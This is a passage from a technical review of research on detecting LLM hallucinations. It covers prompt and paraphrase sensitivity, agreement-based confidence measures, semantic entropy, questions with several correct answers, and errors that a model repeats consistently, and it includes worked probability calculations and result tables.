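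For each question, Ganesh and colleagues calculate the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same choice. They call the question prompt-sensitive if this probability is below 0.8. If nine of ten prompts lead to option A and one to option B, the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the question does not count as prompt-sensitive. They label all answers to prompt-sensitive questions "randomness", including the correct ones, because a user with a slightly different prompt might have got a wrong answer.

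By this classification, most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, while a much larger share of the errors on Med-HALT were random. TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, so it makes sense that its errors would persist. Some of the difference may also come from how the researchers varied the prompts. They didn't paraphrase the questions in either test. On Med-HALT they shuffled the answer options, and on TruthfulQA they changed only the order of the solved examples in the prompt.

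The study also examined four scores intended to detect false answers. Across the 16 models, the scores usually distinguished stable choices from unstable ones more clearly than right answers from wrong ones. However, on questions made from Wikipedia text, a score based on comparing sampled answers separated right from wrong (p = 0.001) more clearly than stable from unstable (p = 0.058).

### Whether the paraphrases keep the meaning

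If a paraphrase changes what a question asks, a model can answer both versions correctly and still look inconsistent. Ganesh and colleagues used machine paraphrases for the Wikipedia questions and did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Faghih and colleagues checked theirs with automatic filters and also had five people judge about 1,250 pairs of questions. The judges agreed with the filters on 92.4% of the pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA.

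These are good rates for single paraphrases, but each question has several. Suppose that 3.1% of the SimpleQA paraphrases change the meaning, that a question has eight of them, and that the faults are independent. The share of questions with at least one faulty paraphrase is then

1 − 0.969⁸ ≈ 0.22

For GSM8K, where 7.6% of paraphrases are faulty, it would be about 47%. A faulty paraphrase doesn't always change the outcome, but a single one can produce a mixed outcome or prevent a perfect score. The mismatch rate is more reliable because one or two bad paraphrases rarely change which outcome is most common.

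The GSM8K results contain a hint of such faults. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for every model, strong or weak, while majority accuracy usually fell much less. A few broken problems in many of the sets would have this effect. (Models that had seen the original wording in training could also do worse on paraphrases, but many questions became right only after rewording, which memorization can't explain.)

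Faghih and colleagues tested a stricter filter on GSM8K, keeping only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. Human agreement rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate hardly changed for Llama-3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%, but it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on the filter. That holds for the weaker models, but for some of the strongest ones the stricter filter removed a third to a half of the measured instability on these problems.

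Strict filters may also bias the results downward. They discard unusual rewordings along with incorrect ones, and real users phrase their questions in more ways than a model following a few hints. Faghih and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds. This is plausible given the limited variety of wordings, but faulty paraphrases can still make the figures too high.

### Searching for a wording that fails

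Ordinary paraphrases show how often a typical rewording changes the answer, but Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, looked for the paraphrases most likely to produce wrong answers. They used two stages to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write them. In the first stage, the model was rewarded for paraphrases that differed from one another and that DeepSeek-V3 judged to have the original meaning. In the second, the reward was higher if another copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which had answered the original question correctly, got the paraphrase wrong.

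The researchers then tried the paraphrases on other models, testing each model only on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had answered 5,437 of 9,910 simple factual questions correctly. It got 9.9% of these wrong when given one paraphrase, and 26.0% wrong at least once when given five. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%.

If every fact were equally likely to produce a failure and each paraphrase were an independent trial, a failure rate of 9.9% would mean that about 41% of facts failed at least once over five paraphrases. The actual figure of 26.0% suggests that GPT-5's failures cluster on certain facts, while other facts produce none. This fits the uneven variation between facts that Mahaut and colleagues found.

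The specially trained model and DeepSeek-V3, which was only given a prompt, wrote paraphrases that caused errors at similar rates. When Qwen2.5-7B answered TruthfulQA questions, the trained model's paraphrases caused errors on 45.5% of them with one attempt and 85.8% with five, compared with 50.8% and 84.5% for DeepSeek-V3's. The prompt was to use confusing constructions such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary user's wording would cause an error.

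A search for paraphrases that cause wrong answers will also find some that change the question's meaning. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of the trained model's first paraphrases, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. If DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepted four or five paraphrases per 100 questions, these could account for much of GPT-5's 6.2% error rate on that test, but not for the 45% to 55% error rates of the models with up to 32 billion parameters.

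### What one right answer shows

Faghih and colleagues estimate what a model knows but can't always retrieve by measuring how many questions it answers correctly in at least one wording. GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least one paraphrase of 20.4% of the SimpleQA questions it had missed in the original wording. The researchers argue that luck is unlikely to explain this. For example, someone who knew only that the capital of France is a city would have thousands of cities to guess from.

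But a model often knows enough to narrow the choice much further. If each wording leads to an independent guess that is right with probability g, the chance of at least one right answer in k wordings is

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − g)^k

| What the model has to guess | g | Chance of a right answer in nine wordings |
|---|---|---|
| A birthday, with no information | 1/365 | 2% |
| A year, when it knows the decade | 1/10 | 61% |
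| One of two candidates | 1/2 | 99.8% |

A model often repeats the same guess, so its guesses aren't independent and the actual chances are usually lower. Still, trying more wordings makes a lucky correct answer more likely. This could happen with the question about the Mufti of Tunisia, where GPT-4.1 accepted almost any number of years. If one paraphrase produced the right number, that would be poor evidence that the model knew it.

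A right answer to most wordings of a question would be stronger evidence of hidden knowledge. Among the questions GPT-4.1 first missed, "right" was the most common outcome for only 7.2%. This test may be too strict, because it counts all the different wrong answers together, and the right answer could be more common than any one of them. The share of missed questions where the model knew the answer but failed to retrieve it could therefore be anywhere from a few percent to 20.4%.

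One could narrow this range by choosing a wrong answer as plausible as the right one and counting how often it appears at least once. Another control would be to ask the original question as many times as the reworded versions, using random sampling. Faghih and colleagues call repeated sampling a complementary approach but do not make this comparison.

A training experiment by Yu and colleagues also casts doubt on measuring a model's knowledge by whether it answers a question correctly in at least one wording. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer their difficult paraphrases correctly, then tested it on simple factual questions that DeepSeek-V3 had reworded. Average accuracy rose from 21.6% to 26.3%, and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%. But the share answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. The model may have forgotten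 some facts, but it is at least as likely that its answers varied less, which left fewer chances for one to be correct by luck.

### Letting a model paraphrase for itself

If a model has knowledge that only some wordings bring out, it might do better by considering several wordings before it answers. Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA. They prompted the model to write paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give one final answer or say that it didn't know.

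Six of the seven models gave more right answers this way. The researchers present this as a partial recovery of hidden knowledge, but most of the models also attempted far more questions. The last column gives the share of right answers among the questions a model attempted:

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
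| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3.1 percentage points and its wrong answers by 28.7. Only about one in ten of its additional answers was right, a smaller share than among its earlier answers. Much of the improvement could therefore come from guessing on questions the model had previously declined to answer. If each wrong answer lost the model one point, as under Kalai's rule with a threshold of 0.5, its score per 100 questions would fall from about −30 to −56.

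The method worked best on GPT-4.1, whose share of right answers rose by 2.4 points while its share of wrong answers rose by only 0.2. Unlike most of the models, GPT-4o declined to answer more often after paraphrasing. It gave fewer right answers, but the answers it did give were slightly more reliable.

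## Agreement across rephrased questions as a measure of confidence

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question in several wordings and count how often its answers agree, which requires only a chat window. This score is less useful the more often the model's wrong answers also agree.

### Ten rephrasings instead of one query

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, make an optimistic case for this method. They tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-2 on multiple-choice school science questions from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. These are open models from 2023, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

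For each question, a separate copy of the model wrote ten rephrasings without seeing the answer options. The model then answered each one, always picking the most likely next token. Its most common answer became the final answer, and the share of rephrasings that produced it was the confidence score.

The researchers compared four kinds of rephrasing. "Reword" replaced words with synonyms, "rephrase" changed the sentence structure, "paraphrase" rebuilt the question more freely, and "expansion" added context. Expansion and rewording worked best on average, but added context can mislead. For example, one question asked which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically. The right answer was saliva in the mouth, but the expanded version mentioned enzyme secretion, and two of the wrong options began with "Enzymes".

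These are the results on ARC-Challenge, with Brier scores on the original scale from 0 to 2:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | One query | 74.2% | 0.258 | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| | Repeated sampling | 74.6% | 0.272 | 0.511 | 0.60 |
| | Expansion | 60.2% | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | One query | 48.3% | 0.517 | 1.034 | 0.50 |
| | Repeated sampling | 43.6% | 0.201 | 0.761 | 0.60 |
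| | Expansion | 37.3% | 0.112 | 0.778 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-13B | One query | 50.8% | 0.492 | 0.983 | 0.50 |
| | Repeated sampling | 46.2% | 0.125 | 0.679 | 0.75 |
| | Expansion | 44.1% | 0.154 | 0.715 | 0.78 |

The single query is a weak baseline because the researchers gave each of its answers a confidence of 1, which makes its ECE equal to its error rate and its AUROC 0.5. Repeated sampling, which asks the model the same question in the same words several times with tokens sampled at random, is a fairer comparison.

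The best kind of rephrasing had a higher AUROC than repeated sampling in all nine combinations of model and question set, and a lower ECE in eight. But repeated sampling had the better Brier score in five, and in two of the other four the scores differed by only 0.001 or 0.002. The Brier scores don't fit the paper's conclusion that a well-chosen rephrasing method matches or beats the alternatives on every measure. The comparison also favours rephrasing, because it compares the best of four rephrasing methods with a single alternative.

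The result was mixed because rephrasing often made the answers worse. Mistral-7B lost 14 percentage points of accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rephrasings destroyed the meaning of the question. Losing the meaning can raise the AUROC, because a question that the model would have answered correctly becomes an error with low agreement, which is easy to detect.

A user could avoid the loss by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rephrasings only to decide whether to trust it. Better paraphrases would also help. When Faghih and colleagues kept only paraphrases that preserved the question's meaning, GPT-4.1's majority answers on SimpleQA were as accurate as its answers to the original questions.

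### Why rewording lowers overconfidence

Yang and colleagues explain the better calibration with a simple mathematical model of a two-option question. Let g be option A's raw score minus option B's, for an average wording. The softmax gives A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−g)). But a language model that always picks the most likely token answers A whenever g is above zero, so a user sees the same answer whether that probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

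Now suppose that each rephrasing adds a random amount to g. If these amounts follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, with mean 0 and scale s, the share of rephrasings that lead to A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/s))

With s = 1, this equals the softmax probability, so counting answers recovers a number that the company may not disclose. A larger s has the same effect as temperature scaling with T = s. Random sampling also adds variation. If this is independent of the variation from rephrasing, the two scales combine as √(s(sampling)² + s(rephrasing)²), so rephrasing lowers confidence further even when the model already samples its answers at random.

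The logistic curve fitted well in the case the paper plots, Mistral-7B on expanded ARC-Challenge questions. However, nothing guarantees that s is the right size. Yang and colleagues chose how much the paraphraser should vary the wording by balancing accuracy against calibration, which requires questions with known answers.

The assumption that the random amounts average zero matters even more. Under it, rewording spreads the answers around the one the model already favours. If the model favours "Sydney" over "Canberra" by g = 8, about 96% of rephrasings lead to "Sydney" even with s = 2.5.

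### What disagreement proves

If a question has one right answer and two wordings lead to different answers, at most one of them can be right. Suppose this happens on a share D of the questions. Accuracy, averaged over the two wordings, can be at most ½ on those questions and at most 1 on the rest:

mean accuracy ≤ (1 − D) × 1 + D × ½ = 1 − D/2

If a model answers 30% of questions differently when they are rephrased, its mean accuracy across the two phrasings is at most 85%. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing any of the right answers.

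The same reasoning applies to ten wordings. On any question, the largest number of right answers is the size of the largest group of matching answers, so accuracy averaged over the wordings can't exceed the average agreement. As an estimate of how often a single wording gets the right answer, agreement can therefore be too high on average but never too low. (The majority answer can do better than this. It could be right on every question with an agreement of only 0.6.)

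The bound can be far above the actual accuracy. BERT-large gave matching answers in 61.1% of pairs in Elazar's study, so D is 0.389 and mean accuracy could be as high as 81%. On the standard wording, it was right 48.1% of the time. The bound counts every matching pair as right, including those where BERT gave the same wrong answer twice.

Agreement also fails as a measure of confidence if a paraphrase changes the question. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B turned a question about somebody's nationality into one about their ethnic background. Accuracy on the paraphrased questions fell from 37.0% to 27.4% when the researchers didn't show the paraphraser the right answer. Someone checking a model's answer without knowing the right one has to paraphrase without that help.

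If up to 5% of the pairs differ in meaning, we can be sure of an error in only D − 0.05 of all pairs. With D = 0.3, this raises the upper limit on mean accuracy from 85% to 87.5%.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement can make an answer more likely to be right, but it doesn't prove that it is. A simple calculation, which uses invented numbers and doesn't come from any of the studies, shows when agreement makes a right answer more likely.

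Suppose that each wording leads to the right answer with probability a, independently of the others, and that two wrong answers coincide with probability λ. Two wordings then agree on the right answer with probability a², and on a wrong one with probability λ(1 − a)². So

P(right | agree) = a² / (a² + λ(1 − a)²)

| Accuracy of one wording (a) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | Agreement helps if λ is below |
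|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 11% | 6% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 82% | 47% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 98% | 92% | 86% | 1 (any λ below 1) |

For a model that is right 40% of the time, agreement can raise the chance of a right answer to 82% or lower it to 33%, depending on how often wrong answers coincide. To find the turning point, we ask when P(right | agree) is greater than a. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and dividing by a gives

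a > a² + λ(1 − a)²

Subtracting a² leaves a(1 − a) > λ(1 − a)², and dividing by (1 − a)² gives

λ < a/(1 − a)

If a is above one half, the right-hand side is more than 1, so agreement always helps. If a is below one half, agreement helps only when the wrong answers are scattered enough.

An answer can be less likely to be right when more wordings agree on it. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so λ is 1. With a = 0.4, an answer is right 31% of the time when two wordings agree on it, but less than 2% of the time when ten do.

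Real wordings aren't independent, since they all go to the same model with the same training. A model that knows a fact will often give it in every wording, and one that doesn't may fail in every wording. Suppose it knows 40% of the facts and always gets those right, and always gets the rest wrong. Then

P(right | agree) = a / (a + λ(1 − a))

This is 87% for λ = 0.1 and 43% for λ = 0.9. In this extreme case, agreement never lowers the chance of a right answer, but it hardly raises it when λ = 0.9. So λ matters a great deal whether or not the wordings are independent.

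λ also differs from one kind of question to another. It is low for guesses at an unknown birthday and close to 1 for a popular misconception. A user looking at ten matching answers can't tell which case applies, so λ has to come from tests on questions with known answers.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known method based on agreement samples several answers to a question without changing its wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

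The method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning, using Kuhn's test of whether two answers imply each other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate the entropy, which measures how spread out they are:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) × ln P(meaning)

If the token probabilities are unavailable, one can use the share of answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well. Here is what it gives for four invented sets of answers about the capital of Australia:

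| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over exact wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 "Canberra", 3 "It's Canberra", 3 "The capital is Canberra" | 1.09 | 0 |
| 4 "Canberra", 3 "It's Canberra", 3 "Sydney" | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10 "Sydney" | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same entropy over exact wordings, although only one contains a factual disagreement. Semantic entropy is higher for the row with the disagreement, but it gives ten identical wrong answers the same score as ten right ones.

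Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a trained probe. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, and the tasks were free-form questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Semantic entropy scored this well even though the tests included errors that a model repeats, which it can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude that many of these models' errors were confabulations, meaning wrong answers that vary when the same question is asked again. The share may well be different in later models.

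Grouping by meaning also causes some false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as 1 October 1998 in some samples and as 1998 in others, the method counted the two answers as different in meaning and flagged the correct answer as a likely confabulation.

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to turn a set of answers into a confidence: entropy, agreement (the share of answers that match the most common one), and the lead of the most common answer over the runner-up. If five of ten answers are "Canberra", agreement is 0.5 whether the other five are all "Sydney" or five different cities. The lead is 0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, where "Canberra" is a much clearer favourite.

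The study sampled 40 answers per question from 11 models on nine sets of reasoning problems. All three measures usually had better (lower) Brier scores than the other methods. For GPT-4, they scored between 0.114 and 0.119, against 0.154 for confidence stated in words and 0.181 for stated percentages. For the largest Llama model, agreement scored 0.154 and sequence probability 0.252. Three to five samples gave much of the benefit, and going beyond 15 or 20 added little.

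Post-training made agreement a poorer guide to correctness in the models that could be compared. For the open model Olmo-7B, agreement's Brier score worsened from 0.202 to 0.239 after instruction tuning and to 0.268 after preference training. This is consistent with post-training making a model's answers agree more often without a matching gain in accuracy, though a fall in accuracy could also have raised the score.

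Agreement was a weaker sign of correctness in a study of harder questions and newer models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 and was lowest for the full-size GPT-4.1 on GPQA. This model's answers agreed with each other more than the "mini" version's did (0.89 against 0.82) but were no more accurate. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

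On 50 GPQA questions, agreement still correlated slightly more strongly with correctness than P(True) or stated confidence did, but the sample was too small to rank the three measures reliably.

### What rewording adds to repeated sampling

Repeated sampling shows how much a model's answers vary under one wording. Suppose a model always answers "Canberra" when asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and always answers "Sydney" when asked "Which city is Australia's capital?" Its answers to either question would agree perfectly across a thousand samples, so only paraphrasing would show that the answer depends on the wording. If instead the model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time under every wording, repeated sampling reveals as much variation as paraphrasing, without the risk of changing the question's meaning.

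Ding found evidence of the first pattern by shuffling the order of the answer options on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of the questions, and the full-size model did so on 56%. The models also chose option D too rarely, regardless of which answer was there. So part of the agreement between samples came from the options' positions rather than the science. Shuffling options isn't paraphrasing, but it reveals a bias that repeated sampling from an unchanged prompt can hide.

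One could separate the two kinds of variation by asking a question in five wordings and sampling four answers to each. If the four answers to each wording match but the answers differ between wordings, the phrasing is responsible. If the answers vary just as much within each wording as between wordings, rewording has added no variation. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a study of how changes to medical cases affect a model's triage decisions. It uses repeated sampling to control for randomness in the output and paraphrasing to control for changes in the input, and calls the two controls "complementary rather than interchangeable".

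The most direct comparison of the two as measures of confidence comes from Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*. They tested both on 16 models and six sets of tasks. These are averages over the models:

| Tasks | Repeated sampling: AUROC / ECE | Paraphrases: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 0.643 / 0.224 | 0.634 / 0.271 |
| School arithmetic | 0.861 / 0.142 | 0.841 / 0.157 |
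| School statistics | 0.577 / 0.382 | 0.547 / 0.406 |
| Facts in biographies | 0.858 / 0.225 | 0.828 / 0.249 |
| Programming | 0.812 / 0.131 | 0.778 / 0.165 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.792 / 0.393 | 0.773 / 0.411 |

Agreement across paraphrases predicts correctness, but only barely on statistics questions. It was slightly worse than repeated sampling on every question set and both measures. Both methods were badly miscalibrated on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of hard factual questions. A third method had the highest AUROC on all six sets. It put a sentence on the same topic before the question and compared the answers with and without it.

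Wu and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to paraphrases that drift in meaning, and cite earlier work showing that machine paraphrases often do. This is plausible, since drift lowers agreement on questions that the model can answer. But drift alone should tend to make agreement too low. Models are usually wrong on SimpleQA Verified, so the ECE of 0.411 there is much more likely to mean that agreement was too high. Most of that excess probably comes from models giving the same wrong answer to different paraphrases.

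Yang and colleagues found a clear advantage for rewording in AUROC, probably in part because their damaged questions added errors that were easy to detect. Mistral-7B's answers also varied little when sampled repeatedly, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.70, so rewording could improve the AUROC much more than it could for Llama-2-13B. I expect paraphrases to be most useful for models whose answers hardly vary between samples, provided someone checks the paraphrases first.

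*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's visible output. No method was best across all four models and four dataset settings, but combinations of several kinds of evidence did well under most conditions.

The number of wordings can also overstate how much evidence there is. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) uses nine paraphrases of each question. If the paraphraser produces only six, the method copies some of them at random to reach nine. Answers to a copied paraphrase can show how much the model's answer varies between samples, but not whether another wording would change it.

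Paraphrases can support a guarantee about a whole set of answers if there are enough questions with known answers. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of options, and uses those questions to set how long the lists must be to contain the right option, say, 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies this to three sets of multiple-choice questions, with a score that takes paraphrases into account. The lists contained the right option between 89.8% and 91.0% of the time, on both original and reworded questions. With a commonly used score, rewording raised the figure from 89.4% to 99.2% on medical questions, so the lists had become longer than necessary. However, the 90% is an average over all the questions, so the lists could leave out the right answer to every question about a popular misconception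 and still meet the target.

### When several answers are right

Disagreement proves an error only if a question has a single right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that have more than one. One example asks for an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of 20 sampled answers, 12 are ibuprofen and 6 are acetaminophen. Those 18 answers are all right, but acetaminophen has an agreement of only 0.3.

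The researchers built a benchmark called MACE, with 12,000 questions on awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers and languages. In a typical question, the model has to name one person who received a certain award between two given years. The researchers could change the number of right answers by widening or narrowing the range of years, while keeping the rest of the question the same. A quarter of the questions have one right answer, and the others have two, four or six. The non-mathematical facts came from the database Wikidata, and ten experts checked the collection for errors and gaps.

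The study applied 15 ways of estimating confidence to nine models from 7 billion parameters upwards, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It used repeated samples of one wording, but answers to paraphrases could split between right answers in the same way. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent:

| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
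| Agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement is 3 points above accuracy when a question has one right answer and 26 points below it when a question has six. As the number of right answers grows, the questions become easier but the model appears less certain.

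The effect was stronger in the larger of the two Llama models. From questions with one right answer to questions with six, agreement fell by 15 points for Llama-3.1-70B but by fewer than 6 for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a larger model has learned more of the right answers and therefore alternates between more of them.

Real users ask both kinds of question, so low agreement can mean either that the model has no reliable answer or that it can give several correct ones. When the researchers mixed all four groups, the AUROC of agreement for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.802 to 0.753, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.789 to 0.725.

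Semantic Confidence Aggregation adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using only the most common one. If the sampled answers are ibuprofen, with a probability of 0.6, and acetaminophen, with 0.3, the confidence is 0.9. A model that spreads its probability over hundreds of guesses will get a low total, because the samples cover only a small part of them. The method has to use token probabilities because the answers' shares of the samples always add up to 1. A total based on shares would be the same for every question, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

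The new score did only slightly better than agreement on the mixed questions, with an AUROC of 0.767 against 0.753, and the two were practically equal on questions with one right answer. The score also doesn't distinguish two right answers from a right one and a wrong one. If a model gives "Canberra" 0.5 and "Sydney" 0.4, the total is again 0.9, although only Canberra is the capital.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the answers conflict. DiNCo's contradiction weights are meant to account for this, so that "Sydney" counts against "Canberra" but ibuprofen hardly counts against acetaminophen. P(True) avoids the problem by judging one answer at a time, and it fell by only 4 points from questions with one right answer to questions with six. But its AUROC on the mixed questions was just 0.667, so agreement was still the better guide to which answers were right.

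## Wrong answers that the model repeats every time

Asking a model the same question again exposes an error only if the model sometimes answers differently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, which they called self-consistent errors.

Their definition starts from the greedy answer, which a model writes by always picking the most likely next token. If that answer is wrong, they draw 15 more at a temperature of 0.5 and compare the meanings with Kuhn's implication test. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

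They counted both kinds of error on questions from SciQ and TriviaQA, using nine chat models from 2024: five sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four sizes of Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

Suppose a small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and a large one gets 150 wrong, and each model repeats the same wrong answer every time on 100 questions. Repeated sampling then misses a quarter of the small model's errors and two thirds of the large one's. Suppose also that the small model gives the right answer every time on 500 questions and the large one on 800. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is then 17% for the small model (100 of 600) and 11% for the large one (100 of 900). A unanimous answer from the large model therefore deserves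 somewhat more trust, even though repeated sampling reveals a smaller share of its errors.

The counts don't show whether large models get the same facts wrong as small ones. An error can also change groups if a smaller model alternates between two wrong answers and a larger one gives the same wrong answer every time.

The temperature matters too, because 0.5 makes a model's favourite answer more dominant than it is at the ordinary setting of 1. If there are only two possible answers and they differ in a single token, the chances are:

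| Probability of the wrong answer at T = 1 | All 15 samples repeat it at T = 1 | All 15 samples repeat it at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 83% |

A model that would give a wrong answer only eight times in ten at the ordinary temperature can therefore easily give it 16 times in a row at this lower one. So some self-consistent errors would vary if the temperature were higher. But right answers would vary more too, so raising the temperature helps to identify errors only if the model gives its right answers higher probability than its wrong ones.

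### Why other confidence scores miss them

Tan and colleagues then built two test sets for each of four models. One combined right answers with self-consistent errors, and the other combined right answers with the same number of inconsistent errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
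| Sequence probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail, because the definition picks out errors whose samples don't differ in meaning. Each of these errors gets an entropy of about 0, the most confident score there is. A right answer can tie with that or look less certain, but it can't look more certain. Since ties count as half,

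AUROC = ½ × (share of right answers whose samples all agree)

which is at most 0.5. An AUROC of 0.46 means that about 92% of the right answers were unanimous too. Over the four models and two question sets the figure ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. (The two values above 0.5 probably arose because semantic entropy used ten samples rather than 15, and an error that didn't vary in one batch can vary in another.)

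The definition doesn't require the other methods to fail. P(True) depends on how the model judges an answer, and a probe depends on the model's activations, so either could contain a sign of error that doesn't appear in the samples. Both performed well above chance, so they did contain some. Their performance still dropped considerably, partly because a model that repeats an answer 15 times usually gives it a high probability, and P(True) is likely to be high for the same answers.

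The researchers selected the wrong answers for consistency but not the right ones. For Llama on SciQ, this explains at most part of the gap in AUROC between consistent and inconsistent errors. About 8% of the right answers varied. Even if all of these scored below every error, leaving them out would raise the AUROC of P(True) only from 0.63 to about 0.68 and that of the better probe from 0.79 to about 0.86, still below the 0.76 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors. A lack of suitable training examples doesn't explain the gap either, because the researchers trained each probe on the kind of error it later had to detect.

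### A second model that reads the answer

If a model's own activations say too little about these errors, another model's may say more. Tan and colleagues give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's activations. The final score combines both probes:

score = (1 − w) × first model's probe + w × verifier's probe

The weight w is the value that works best on a separate set of questions with known answers. The verifier processes the answer once and generates no text, so it uses much less compute than sampling 10 or 20 more answers.

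With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, the AUROC for Llama's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87, and from 0.73 to 0.83 for the probes trained on TriviaQA. The gain was between 0.015 and 0.10 across all four models, both question sets and both ways of training.

The method relies on the observation that models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But this is one pair, and Llama is five times the size of Qwen, so it may know many facts that Qwen doesn't. The figure also doesn't show whether Llama was right, gave varying answers or repeated a different mistake on the other 90.4%. Two models of similar ability trained on much the same text could share more errors, so the overlap needs to be measured again for newer pairs such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

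A test of four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's errors suggests that a verifier's size matters more than its family. The model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised it to 0.836 (Qwen) or 0.845 (Llama), while a verifier of about 70 billion raised it to 0.869 (Qwen) or 0.879 (Llama). With the large Qwen verifier the best value of w was 1, so the smaller model's activations added nothing. Some of the benefit therefore comes from using a more capable model, and anyone who can run one might do better to ask it the question directly.

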